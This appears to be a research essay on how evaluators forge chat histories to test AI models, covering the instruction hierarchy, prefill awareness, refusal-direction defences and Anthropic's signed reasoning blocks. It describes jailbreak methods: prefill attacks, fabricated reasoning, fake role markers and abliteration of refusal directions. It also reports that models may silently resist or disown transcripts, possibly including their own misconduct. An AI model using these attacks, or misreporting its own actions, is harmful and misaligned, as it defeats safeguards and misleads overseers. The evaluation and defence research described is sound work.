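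The models' behaviour fits this reading. Fabricated reasoning placed in a user message got several OpenAI models to comply with harmful requests in 61% of cases, but only 10% once another model had rewritten the same argument in a different style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. That is hard to reconcile with Zhan and colleagues' 58-point effect on Llama 3.1, where the wording was the same in both versions and only the tokens differed. Models probably use both style and tokens, to degrees that vary by model. An evaluator forging a history should therefore get both the style and the labels right.

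### What evaluators keep and lose

Protecting the markers barely limits evaluators if the API accepts messages labelled as the assistant's. The server puts the same reserved tokens around an invented assistant turn as around a real one, so evaluators can still run the tests that remain possible under a prefill ban. A labelled turn also imitates a real one more closely than fake markers typed into a user message, because the model receives the real tokens.

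The evaluator loses tests that need control of the raw sequence. The clearest example is removing or altering the chat template to see whether a model's refusals depend on it. Jiang and colleagues could run this test on GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's cloud service, but had to leave out Gemini and Claude because those APIs offered no way to do it. An evaluator with the weights can always run it, but the results need a control. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss does not work correctly without the Harmony format, so a model that gives few harmful answers in the wrong format may be giving few sensible answers of any kind. Running the same test on harmless questions would show whether it still answers sensibly.

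Evaluators also can't supply text in the reasoning channel, except on APIs like DeepSeek's that let the client do so. Brůna and colleagues point out that this depends on the software around a model, not its weights. With gpt-oss, an evaluator can write the reasoning, leave the channel empty, or read the raw reasoning, which OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes as meant for analysis and safety research. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) wrote the opening tokens of replies for 50 models with public weights and got harmful answers from all of them.

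An API may also require roles to appear in a normal order. An evaluator might want to test how an agent responds to a tool result it never requested, two assistant turns in a row, or a system message that arrives mid-task. Faulty agent software could produce any of these sequences. If the server rejects them, only someone who writes the tokens directly can find out how the model would respond.

Outsiders also can't compare reserved tokens with ordinary ones through an API that accepts only text. They can send marker strings to a closed model and count how often it obeys them, but a low count could be due to the tokenizer, the model's training or a filter in front of both. Even results for a public model can be hard to interpret when someone else runs the server. Zhan and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded in 65.9% of InjecAgent cases through a hosted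 API, but in 84.8% on a server Zhan's team controlled. Encoding may explain some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because attacks without markers also succeeded more often on the team's own server (20.4% against 10.7%).

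## What happens when the model itself distrusts turns it did not write?

Prefill bans and chat template protections are enforced on the server, so they don't restrict an evaluator who runs the model on their own machines. But developers can also train a model to treat assistant turns as having no authority over its rules, or to recover when a reply has started badly. This training changes the weights, so it also affects tests run by evaluators who have them. Those evaluators can at least look inside the model to measure the effect, and can train the model further to remove it. An evaluator with only API access can do neither, and may not be able to tell whether a model behaved well or just didn't accept the transcript.

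### Ranking instructions by who gave them

The instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources that a model is trained to follow when their instructions conflict. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in 2024, mainly to counter prompt injection. Models at the time often gave a stranger's text on a web page as much weight as the developer's instructions. The team generated examples of conflicting instructions and trained GPT-3.5 to ignore the lower-ranked ones. The trained model also resisted kinds of attack that the examples had not covered.

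OpenAI wrote a similar ranking into its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The first edition, from May 2024, ranked platform (OpenAI itself) first, followed by developer, user and tool, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that edition. Models also had to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as "information rather than instructions to follow", unless unquoted text told them otherwise.

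The levels have since changed. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide that links to the December 2025 edition, lists them as root, system, developer and user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that root and system rules are hard limits that neither developers nor users can override. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also contains defaults that users and developers can change, at the user level and at a lower "guideline" level. A hard rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a request to be roasted conflicts only with a low-ranked default against abuse, so the model should generally comply.

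Assistant messages appear in none of these lists. They record what the model has said and have no authority to grant permission or change a rule. Tool messages ranked lowest in 2024. By early 2025 the lowest rank belonged to untrusted data, and models ignore instructions in it by default, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The same commentary says that when instructions at the same level conflict, explicit ones override implicit ones, and if that doesn't settle the conflict, later ones override earlier ones.

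OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which says the guidance now follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. The announcement mentions no change to the ranks.

The hierarchy can work only if the model can identify the source of each piece of text. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that models do this partly by style, so a passage in the right style may get more authority than its label allows. The hierarchy may therefore miss a forgery that imitates the style well, even if it stops clumsier ones.

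### When a past turn says that a rule no longer applies

Suppose an airline uses a closed model to answer customers. The developer's message requires a manager's approval for any refund above £200. An evaluator wants to know whether the model will keep breaking this rule once it has started. The evaluator forges a history in which a customer asks for £900 and the assistant replies that a manager has waived the limit in this case. The customer then writes, "Great, please send it."

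Under OpenAI's ranks, the developer's rule still applies. The customer ranks below the developer and can't lift it, and the assistant turn has no authority. The turn might still be evidence that a manager approved the refund, but the history contains no tool result or developer message to support that. The assistant label doesn't make the claim more credible, because the application sets the label, as OpenAI (2024) noted. The model ought to look for the approval or ask for it, and hold the payment until it has confirmation.

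If the waiver came from the developer instead, the model should pay, because a later developer message outranks the customer and replaces the developer's earlier rule. On APIs that accept system messages mid-conversation, a system message could also lift the limit.

Suppose the evaluator runs the forged version 100 times and the model never pays the refund. The model may follow refund rules whatever it has said before. Or it might have acted on a waiver it had invented itself, but didn't pay here because it gave no weight to a claim in an assistant turn, or because the turn didn't read like its own writing. The evaluator wanted to measure the model's tendency to continue, but can't tell from the null result which explanation is right.

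A little algebra shows how large the error can be. Let d be the share of runs in which the model distrusts the forged turn, m the rate of misbehaviour when it accepts the turn, and m′ the rate when it doesn't. The evaluator observes

r = (1 − d) × m + d × m′

A hypothetical model might distrust the turn in 60% of runs and never misbehave in those, but misbehave in 20% of the others. Its observed rate of misbehavior would be 8%, the same as that of a model that accepts every turn and misbehaves 8% of the time. In real use, where the earlier turns are the model's own, the first model would misbehave 20% of the time, two and a half times as often as the second. If a model always distrusts the turn and never misbehaves when suspicious, the test detects no misbehavior, however often the model would misbehave if it accepted the turn.

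The evaluator can test why the model refuses by changing the source of the waiver. If the model pays when the developer grants the waiver but not when an assistant turn reports one, the refusals came from how the model views that turn. They are then weak evidence of what the model would do after inventing a waiver itself.

The hierarchy matters less when a forged turn only describes something the model supposedly did. "I have already sent the £900" contains no instruction or claim of permission to rank, so what matters is whether the model accepts the turn as its own.

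### How well models recognise inserted text

Wang and colleagues, four of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, use "prefill awareness" to mean a model's ability to tell inserted or edited text from its own output. This is hard to measure with harmful text, because a model may refuse to continue it without noticing that someone else wrote it. The team's preference test therefore asks a model questions with no moral weight, such as whether it prefers tea or coffee. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and the team removed duplicates, leaving 1,527. The team worded each question seven ways and kept it for a given model only if that model chose the same option every time.

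They then inserted text in one of three places: the model's reasoning, roughly the first 25 words of its answer, or a complete past turn. Some of the text argued for the option the model preferred and some for the other, so the team could check whether a model was noticing the insertion itself or only an opinion it didn't share.

The team scored detection and resistance separately. To measure detection, they asked the model after its reply whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. The model could answer only "me" or "not me", without reasoning first. To measure resistance, they had GPT-5 judge whether the model's final position departed from the one in the inserted text. A model can therefore resist inserted text without detecting it, or detect it and follow it anyway.

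Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were, and never disowned text that it had written. The team also reports balanced accuracy, which is

(share of inserted texts flagged + share of genuine texts accepted) ÷ 2

Always giving the same answer would score 50% on this measure. Claude scored between 55% and 68%, which is far from reliable, but it raised no false alarms, so a "not me" answer in this experiment was informative.

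Detection and resistance often came apart. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 4.5's trials in which it did one without the other.

| Where the text was | Flagged it but followed it | Did not flag it but departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 4% | 28% |

These figures also indicate that forged past turns are the hardest for Claude to spot. Claude flagged at least 28% of the inserted openings, and its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning implies about 35%, so the low figure of 9% must belong to past turns. This helps evaluators, because a prefill ban still allows them to insert complete past turns. But in 28% of the past-turn trials, Claude went back to its own preference without flagging anything, and an evaluator who looked only for complaints about the transcript would have missed all of these cases.

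Across all eight models, balanced detection accuracy had almost no correlation with resistance (r = 0.08). Detection and resistance seem to depend on different features of the text. When a different model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often but did not consistently resist it more. Resistance depended much more on whether the text opposed the model's preference. When it did, the odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher, depending on the model.

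A model's resistance to a forged turn is therefore weak evidence that it suspects the forgery. A model with a firm preference for indie games may return to it after any argument for blockbusters, even one it wrote itself. If the same is true of misconduct, a model that abandons a crime forged into its history may be showing a real aversion to crime, which is what the evaluator hoped to find. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to distinguish this from true prefill awareness by behaviour alone.

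The detection rate also depends heavily on how the evaluator asks. It fell when the team's question no longer mentioned prefill attacks, and rose when the model could reason first or had a detailed description of the method. Under the strongest prompting the team tried, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the edits to its reasoning. Warning models before they replied raised detection and resistance, but also made them suspicious of genuine text. The 9% to 35% range is therefore a low estimate of what Claude can detect when asked, and it doesn't measure how often Claude considers the possibility of tampering unprompted.

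### What an 88% disowning rate is worth

Wang and colleagues also asked models this question at the end of misalignment-continuation tests, where the transcript shows the assistant already engaged in serious misconduct. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts. But every transcript in that test was forged, so denial was always correct, and a model that denied all wrongdoing, including its own, would have scored 100%. The team had no genuine transcripts of Claude's misconduct to rule this out. The absence of false alarms on questions about tea and coffee doesn't rule it out either, because a model may be willing to admit to a preference but not to serious misconduct.

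In other experiments, the team collected 17,835 harmless transcripts, some of chats and some of models using tools, and asked models which ones were their own. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a transcript if the fix had worked. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost every SWE-bench transcript, including most of its own successful ones. If failing at a programming task can make a model deny authorship, misconduct might well do the same.

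Formatting can also reveal to a model that it did not write a transcript. The team's testing software, the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them at one stage of the process. The tags were visible only in the raw API requests. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a sign that the messages were not its own, and attribution rates changed substantially once the team removed them. A model that spots a stray tag has detected a fault in the test software, which is little evidence of whether it can recognise its own writing. An evaluator who never reads the raw requests could easily confuse the two.

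Performance also varied between settings in a way that a general sense of authorship wouldn't explain. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the SWE-bench transcripts and was close to chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

To control for such differences, the team took fixed conversations from two public collections and replaced one assistant turn in some of them. Each of 14 models then estimated how likely it was that someone had tampered with a given turn. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Given one original turn and one replacement, it would have rated the replacement as more suspicious about 80% of the time. The models had not written the original turns, which came from older public conversations, so the result shows only that they can detect when a turn doesn't fit.

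When the team asked the models to continue these conversations, the models almost never objected. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 raised the matter unprompted. In one published example, the assistant in the transcript boasts of identity theft and phone cloning. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to keep helping and said that the earlier responses were not things it would say.

This is somewhat reassuring for continuation tests, because a suspicion that appears only when the model is questioned may not have influenced what it did. But the preference experiment showed how often a model can change its behavior without saying so, so the lack of an objection doesn't prove that the model accepted the history.

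Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators make important prefills more realistic and report detection and resistance separately. An evaluator can ask about authorship after the tested behaviour, so that the question can't influence the result, and can also ask it about genuine transcripts from the same model. The evaluator still can't correct the score by discarding flagged runs. Claude followed many of the prefills it flagged, so flagged runs aren't necessarily spoiled, and some unflagged runs may be.

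### Training models to recover from a bad opening

A model can also resist a forged opening without identifying who wrote it. The established method is to train it on replies that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. Three papers from 2026 go further by working on the model's internal signals that produce refusals.

As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Refusals depend heavily on a direction in the space of these numbers, which researchers can estimate as

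refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Removing this direction from the activations makes many models stop refusing. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call such models fail-open, because disabling one mechanism is enough to disable refusal. Their training method gives a model backup ways to refuse. They find a direction that the model needs in order to refuse, block it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then repeat this with the next direction, keeping the earlier ones blocked. After ten rounds, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to only 1% of harmful requests, even with all ten directions removed.

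This training uses no prefills, so a prefill attack is a fair test of whether its benefits carry over. Coalson and Hong supplied between 5 and 25 tokens of a compliant answer to each of five models. Training reduced the attack's average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. After training, the attack succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, but still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B. Without Llama 3 8B, the average would be about 6%.

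Llama 3 8B was also the model the training protected best against ordinary jailbreak prompts, with six attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time on average. A model can evidently resist nearly all such prompts and still finish a harmful answer that someone else has started. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need explicit training on prefills.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, include such training, although their main target is a different attack. In abliteration, someone who holds the weights estimates the refusal direction and edits the weights to erase it permanently. INSEP makes the direction harder to estimate by training the model until its activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along it. The quantity that the training reduces is

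(difference between the two averages)² ÷ (sum of the two variances)

Other parts of the training preserve the model's refusals and its normal answers, and one part rewards it for refusing after a compliant opening. The openings vary at every step, so the model can't just memorise a few. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average harm score under prefill attack fell from 0.101 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. One rival defence reached 0.002, but its answers were less coherent and less direct. Brugere and colleagues measured such side effects because a model that produces nonsense also gets a low harm score.

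Fail-closed alignment and INSEP both change the model's weights. For fail-closed alignment, Coalson and Hong mostly retrained the whole model, but they also got good results by training an adapter, a small set of added weights. INSEP always uses an adapter.

J-Anchor acts while the model is running and does not change its weights. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) first tracked two internal signals, one associated with refusal and one with harmfulness, as a model read a forged opening. Both faded as the opening got longer. By the end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level of a harmless conversation, but the harmfulness signal was still detectable. The model apparently retained some information that the request was harmful but no longer tended to refuse it.

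The method measures both signals at the last point before the supplied text begins and uses the readings to set a target:

target = ρ × the larger of the two signals at that point
correction = target − current refusal signal, if this is above zero

The strength setting ρ was 2 or 3, depending on the model. When the refusal signal falls below its target, the software adds the missing amount to the activations. It does not intervene if neither signal was high to begin with. On three models with public weights, J-Anchor cut the success rate of fixed openings from between 54.1% and 89.0% to at most 3.8%. With 500-token openings, the rate fell from at least 83% to at most 2.5%. J-Anchor was less effective on a fourth model, Qwen3 8B, where one set of long openings still succeeded 11.5% of the time.

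The protection modestly increased needless refusals on some models. Qwen3.5 4B, for example, refused 17.0% of the harmless requests in one test set, up from 11.7%. Restoring refusal can't be the only thing that helps on Gemma 4, because Yang, Zhao and Li got nearly the same protection there by pushing the activations in random directions. Random pushes worked far less well on the other models.

All three papers tested fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the models mostly answered without reasoning first. The papers show what a provider could do, but give no evidence about which defences protect the leading closed models.

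Evaluators need to distinguish a model that recovers from any harmful opening from one that recovers only from openings that look foreign, but the two could produce identical transcripts when tested with a forged opening. The methods in these papers respond to the content of the text and don't try to identify its author. If such a method makes a model refuse after a forged opening, the model should also be more likely to stop when it starts a harmful answer itself, so the test result carries over to real use, at least roughly. If the model refuses because it has recognised a forgery, the result doesn't carry over, because the model wouldn't be suspicious of a harmful opening it wrote itself.

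### Measuring and removing the effect with the weights in hand

An evaluator with access to the model's weights can try to tell these two models apart. Yang, Zhao and Li's measurements suggest looking for an internal signal that distinguishes inserted text from the model's own, suppressing it, and running the test again. If the model then continues the misconduct, it probably stopped before because it recognized the inserted text. If it still stops, it is more likely averse to what the transcript shows.

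J-Anchor doesn't hinder this evaluator, who can run the model without it. If a closed provider used J-Anchor, an outside evaluator couldn't switch it off and might not know it was there, since the model would just seem to be good at refusing.

Further training can also remove the distrust, for example by rewarding the model for treating every assistant turn as its own, but the evaluator is then testing a different model. If the retrained model completes a crime begun in forged turns, the training may have exposed a tendency that the distrust was hiding, or it may have weakened the model's refusals in general. Testing the retrained model on harmful requests with no forged history would help separate these explanations, since a general weakening should show up there too.

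For now, most models with public weights need no such treatment before a prefill test. Struppek and colleagues got harmful answers from all 50 they tried. Defences like INSEP could change that, because they aim to preserve a model's refusals even when someone edits its weights. But Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against harmful fine-tuning, which retrains a model to comply, so it is unknown whether INSEP would withstand further training by an evaluator.

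## How does signed conversation state work, and which edits does it reject?

Signed conversation state is history with a cryptographic tag that lets the provider detect changes made by the client. Since September 2026, Anthropic has used such tags to tie Claude's reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If an evaluator edits an early turn and then sends back reasoning from a later one, the API rejects the request or removes the reasoning. The tags don't protect the text of the conversation itself, so an evaluator can still send a forged history without the reasoning.

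### Why clients store reasoning they cannot read

A model that reasons before it answers may need that reasoning again on the next request. Suppose Claude calls a tool to look up a booking. Its reply pauses until the client returns the tool's output, and then Claude continues the same reply. Without the earlier reasoning, it would have to work out again why it made the call. The API keeps nothing between requests by default, so someone has to store the reasoning.

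*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google avoid the cost of storing a model's reasoning by sending it to the client, which returns it with each new message. The companies encrypt the reasoning first because readable reasoning would help competitors train their own models and can contain private or harmful details that the answer leaves out.

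According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the API puts Claude's reasoning in a thinking block with a text field and a signature field. The text field holds a summary written by a different model or, by default on newer models, is empty. The signature field holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. When the client sends the block back, the server decrypts the signature field and gives the model its original reasoning. If the client adds text to an empty text field, the server ignores it, so evaluators can't rewrite Claude's reasoning that way.

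Evaluators also can't be sure what a block contains, even with a summary. Panfilov and colleagues recovered some of the hidden reasoning and found several summaries that misrepresented it. For one competition geometry problem, the summary showed Claude Opus 4.8 working patiently towards a solution, but in the recovered text the model began by recognising the problem and stating the answer. The team couldn't check the recovered text against the original, though the length of what they recovered closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the API reported.

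### What a message authentication code proves

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that a server computes from a message m and a secret key k:

t = MAC(k, m)

When the message comes back, the server recomputes the tag and compares it with the original. Changing even one character of the message changes the tag, and in practice nobody can compute the new tag without the key. A match therefore proves that someone with the key tagged exactly this message. Checking a MAC requires the secret key, whereas anyone can check a digital signature with a public key. A MAC is enough here because the provider both makes and checks the tags.

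A match proves nothing about anything outside m. If m is only the reasoning, a client can copy a genuine block into a different conversation and the tag will still match. To prevent this, the provider has to include the context in what the tag covers. A common method is authenticated encryption with associated data. The server encrypts the reasoning r and computes a tag over both r and some extra data a:

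(encrypted reasoning, t) = Encrypt(k, r, a)

Real schemes also mix in a number that the server uses only once. To open the block later, the server must supply the same a. Which edits it can detect depends on what it put in a.

| What the tag covers | What the server can detect |
|---|---|
| The reasoning only | A change to the reasoning |
| The preceding conversation as well | An edited history, or a block moved to another conversation |
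| The model as well | A block sent to a different model |
| The account as well | A block sent from a different account |

AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide to Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 on Amazon's cloud service, describes only the first kind of protection. It says that the signature field verifies that Claude generated the block. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accepted blocks outside the conversations that produced them. The team told the companies, and by August its attacks no longer worked.

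### A proposal to bind each block to its history

Panfilov and colleagues propose that providers put the account, the session and a link to the previous block into the associated data. The link uses a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes at all. In slightly simplified notation, the tag on block n + 1 would cover

link = H(account, session, H(block n, salt₂), salt₁)

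where the salts are extra values mixed into the hash. Each block depends directly on the one before it and so, indirectly, on all the earlier ones. A series of fingerprints built this way is called a hash chain.

The team decided against tying every block to the complete transcript, arguing that this would break forking a conversation, shortening it and moving it to a cheaper model. Customers have good reasons to do all three. The argument seems too pessimistic about forks. If a fork keeps everything up to the branching point, the history before each remaining block is unchanged, so a tag over that history would still match. Shortening is harder to allow, because a summary replaces the text that the tag covers.

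The proposal also recommends that a server never accept the same reasoning block twice, even within one session, which would cause evaluators more trouble. Read literally, this rule would stop ordinary conversations on a stateless API, where the client resends every earlier block with each message. It would also stop branching, since two branches share the blocks before the fork. Anthropic's published rules contain no such limit.

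Even a perfect binding can't make the reasoning fully secret, because any model that receives a block has to read its contents, and a user might still get the model to repeat them. Panfilov and colleagues therefore also recommend training models to refuse such requests. Anthropic says that on several recent Claude models, the API may refuse requests that try to draw the reasoning out into the visible reply.

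### What Anthropic checks

Anthropic calls its version preserved thinking and introduced it with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Whenever a client sends back a thinking block, the API checks that the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message are the same as when Claude produced the block. The check excludes other thinking blocks, but each block records which one preceded it.

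According to Anthropic, a client can change settings outside the conversation, such as the effort level or the maximum length of a reply, without affecting the check. An evaluator can therefore vary effort from the same starting point and keep the earlier reasoning. But adding an ordinary tool, or rewording the description of an existing one, invalidates all the reasoning that follows.

Sometimes a request fails even though the evaluator has edited nothing. If a message includes an image by its web address, the API checks the image itself, so a link that always returns the latest screenshot will fail the check when the screenshot changes. Tools supplied by an outside server can cause the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, any change in that server's tool list counts as an edit for blocks from Fable 5.2, but not for blocks from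 Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

By default, the API responds to a failed check with a 400 error that identifies the first block that failed. With a beta setting, the client can have the API drop that block and every later thinking block instead. The request then succeeds, and the response lists the dropped blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* recommends this only as a stopgap, because it can greatly increase the number of tokens the model produces.

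An error is safer for an evaluation because it can't change the experiment unnoticed. But the original version of the rules made an exception for Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests together. The service dropped the failing blocks unless the client asked for errors. An evaluator who moved a test to the batch service could lose the reasoning in every edited run and still get a full set of results.

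Whether the check applies depends on the model and the age of the account. The cut-off is 00:00 UTC on 31 August 2026.

| Model | Release | Checked on accounts created from 31 August | Checked on older accounts | Blocks tied to the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Yes | No | Yes |
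| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic also names Mythos 5.1 as a model with preserved thinking, but its table of affected accounts leaves that model out.

Two evaluators can therefore send the same edited history to Opus 5.5 and get different results, because the request fails on a newer account, while on an older one the reasoning reaches the model despite the edit. Anthropic says the API has been able to report these tolerated mismatches on request since 14 September. Evaluators who publish results from edited conversations should say which kind of account they used.

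Anthropic's stated purpose is to make it harder to distill Claude, that is, to train a rival model on its outputs without permission. Anthropic says that distillers run industrial-scale campaigns, some with thousands of fake accounts, and that they could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block. Anthropic began with new accounts because most distillation-related abuse came from them.

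The reasoning is worth protecting to hinder distillation. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a small Qwen model on material from GPT-5.4 mini. Training on the answers alone gave 68.4% accuracy on a set of maths problems, and adding reconstructed reasoning raised this to 76.0%. The researchers never saw the real reasoning, but trained another model to reconstruct it from the visible answers and summaries. Preserved thinking can't prevent this kind of reconstruction, so it can make distillation less effective or more expensive but can't stop it. Anthropic's explanation gives no figures for how much difference the check has made.

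### Six changes to a five-message conversation

The toy hash chain below illustrates how such a check might work. Anthropic has published its rules but not its mechanism, and the arithmetic in this example would be far too weak for real use.

Return to the airline whose system prompt requires a manager's approval for any refund above £200. The conversation has five messages:

1. The customer asks for a £900 refund.
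2. Claude asks for the booking number.
3. The customer gives it.
4. Claude says that a manager will have to approve the refund.
5. The customer asks how long that will take.

A Claude reply can start with more than one thinking block. Here, message 2 starts with blocks A and B, and message 4 starts with block C.

The toy server turns every text into a number. The system prompt is 20, and the five messages are 11, 14, 9, 12 and 7. The server keeps a running fingerprint of the conversation, which starts at 20 and changes with each message:

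new fingerprint = last two digits of (3 × old fingerprint + number of the next message)

The fingerprint is 71 after message 1, 27 after message 2 and 90 after message 3. The server then makes a tag for each thinking block from the fingerprint just before that message, the number for the reasoning, the tag of the previous thinking block and a secret key, which is 40:

tag = last two digits of (fingerprint + reasoning + previous tag + key)

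If the reasoning in A, B and C has the numbers 5, 8 and 3, the tags are

A: 71 + 5 + 0 + 40 = 116, so the tag is 16
B: 71 + 8 + 16 + 40 = 135, so the tag is 35
C: 90 + 3 + 35 + 40 = 168, so the tag is 68

Each block also stores the previous block's tag. When the conversation comes back, the server recomputes every tag from the history it receives. If a block has another thinking block before it in the request, the server also checks that the earlier block's tag matches the one stored in the later block.

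| Change | What the toy server finds | Blocks still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Append Claude's reply and a new customer message | The fingerprints before A, B and C are the same | A, B, C |
| Cut message 5 and branch with a different question | The fingerprints before A, B and C are the same | A, B, C |
| Edit the system prompt, from 20 to 21 | A's tag comes out as 19 instead of 16, and the others also change | None |
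| Rewrite Claude's words in message 2, from 14 to 15 | C's tag comes out as 71 instead of 68 | A, B |
| Remove block A | B is now first, so there is no earlier block to compare | B, C |
| Remove block B | C stored the tag 35, but the block before it has the tag 16 | A |

Five of these results match rules that Anthropic has published. The result for branching is an inference, because the published rules do not mention branching. Under those rules, deleting or editing a message invalidates the thinking blocks that come after it. In the example, no thinking block comes after message 5, so replacing that message should not invalidate any.

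If the inference is right, evaluators can still branch from a real conversation and keep all of Claude's reasoning, as long as each branch only adds to the shared history. For example, an evaluator could stop at message 4 and continue with an angry customer in one branch and a patient one in another. They couldn't edit message 1 to make the customer angry and still keep the reasoning.

### Edited text without its reasoning

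Preserved thinking protects the reasoning, but the evaluator can still edit the text. Anthropic's rule is "don't keep a thinking block behind a prefix you've rewritten." If the evaluator rewrites message 2 so that Claude appears to say a manager has waived the limit, block C fails the check, but the evaluator can leave that block out and send everything else.

According to the documentation, a client may omit earlier thinking blocks outside a round of tool calls, as long as it doesn't remove one from between two that it keeps. Anthropic says Claude's current thinking mode doesn't require a thinking block at the start of any past assistant turn. The older extended mode required one at the start of the last assistant turn. A history that the evaluator has entirely invented contains no thinking blocks, so the signature check has nothing to reject. The separate ban on prefills still applies to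 an unfinished last turn.

Leaving out the reasoning changes the information available to the model. In the refund case, the conversation would show that Claude had told the customer a manager must approve the payment, but not how Claude had reached that decision. Claude might reach the same decision again or a different one. Anthropic says that replacing a long conversation with a summary, which removes all the earlier reasoning, works about as well as more elaborate methods for most tasks. But that claim is about task performance, and it may not hold for whether Claude continues misconduct.

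The missing reasoning can also make a comparison harder to interpret. The edited conversation differs from the original in the wording of message 2 and also lacks block C, so if Claude pays the refund only in the edited version, either change could be the cause. The evaluator can control for this by removing block C from the original as well, which the rules permit. The two versions then differ only in the wording, though neither exactly matches what Claude would see in real use.

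The same problem affects the control proposed earlier for forged waivers, in which the developer grants the waiver instead of the assistant. Anthropic lets developers add a system message partway through a conversation, and because this is an addition, all the existing reasoning stays valid. With the forged assistant waiver, the evaluator loses block C. A fair comparison would again have to remove the same reasoning from both versions.

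Anthropic also offers other additions that customers can use instead of edits. A client can announce that a tool has become available or unavailable, or add a reminder that disappears after one turn but stays in the stored history. Evaluators can use these to test how Claude reacts when its situation changes, but not what it would have done had the situation been different from the start, because Claude can see that the change came later.

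To save space, the software around long-running agents often summarises the oldest turns and keeps the recent ones word for word. The reasoning in those recent turns then fails the check because the history before it has changed. Since 14 September, the API has been able to write the summary itself and return it as a signed block, so the reasoning in the turns that follow can stay valid. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* confirms that a summary written by the client does not allow this.

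A client's summary still passes the check if no later reasoning is sent with it. The Mythos 5 investigation continued from an edited summary. An evaluator should be able to do the same on the public API by starting a new conversation from that summary, because the model would then produce its first thinking block after reading it.

Within a round of tool calls, Anthropic tells clients to return every thinking block unchanged. If the conversation history is incompatible with thinking, the API may turn thinking off for that request without reporting an error. Evaluators who start a test in the middle of a task should check that the reply contains a thinking block. If it doesn't, the API may have turned thinking off, or Claude may have skipped it because the request was easy.

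### Moving a conversation to another model or account

Evaluators who replay one model's transcript on another face a second restriction, because only some Claude models can read another model's thinking blocks. Usually the newer or more capable model can read the older one's. On Anthropic's own API, for example, Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Opus 5.5, but not the reverse. When a model can't read a block, the API drops the block but keeps the text and tool calls, and the request succeeds.

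Anthropic presents this restriction as another measure against distillation, since a less capable model may have weaker safeguards. It also makes evaluators' comparisons uneven. Fable 5.2 receives both the replies and the reasoning when evaluators replay a conversation from Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 receives only the replies when they replay one from Fable 5.2. Evaluators can remove the reasoning in both directions, or use a beta setting that adds a list of the dropped blocks to the response, with the reason for each.

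This is also Anthropic's main documented way of handling histories from another model. The client sends everything, and the API drops the reasoning that the new model can't read. A conversation from another company's model contains no Claude thinking blocks, so it should pass as ordinary messages, like a history that the evaluator wrote by hand.

A third restriction, on Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, is that a thinking block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation. If an unlinked account sends the block, the API drops it without returning an error.

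Anthropic gives two reasons for account-bound thinking. Distillers will find it harder to continue their transcripts from a new account after a ban, and a leaked transcript is less likely to expose private information hidden in the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues found evidence of the second risk in 6,708 agent sessions that developers had put online. In 4.9% of them, the hidden reasoning contained at least one sensitive item, such as a password or a personal email address. Developers could clean the visible text before publishing it, but they couldn't read the encrypted reasoning.

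Account binding makes it harder for outside groups to check each other's work. If one institute sends another a complete transcript with every thinking block intact, the second institute's runs will still start without the reasoning. The two teams may then disagree about how a model behaves because only the first team's runs included the reasoning. Among the newest models, only Opus 5.5 produces blocks that still work in other accounts.

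### OpenAI and Google

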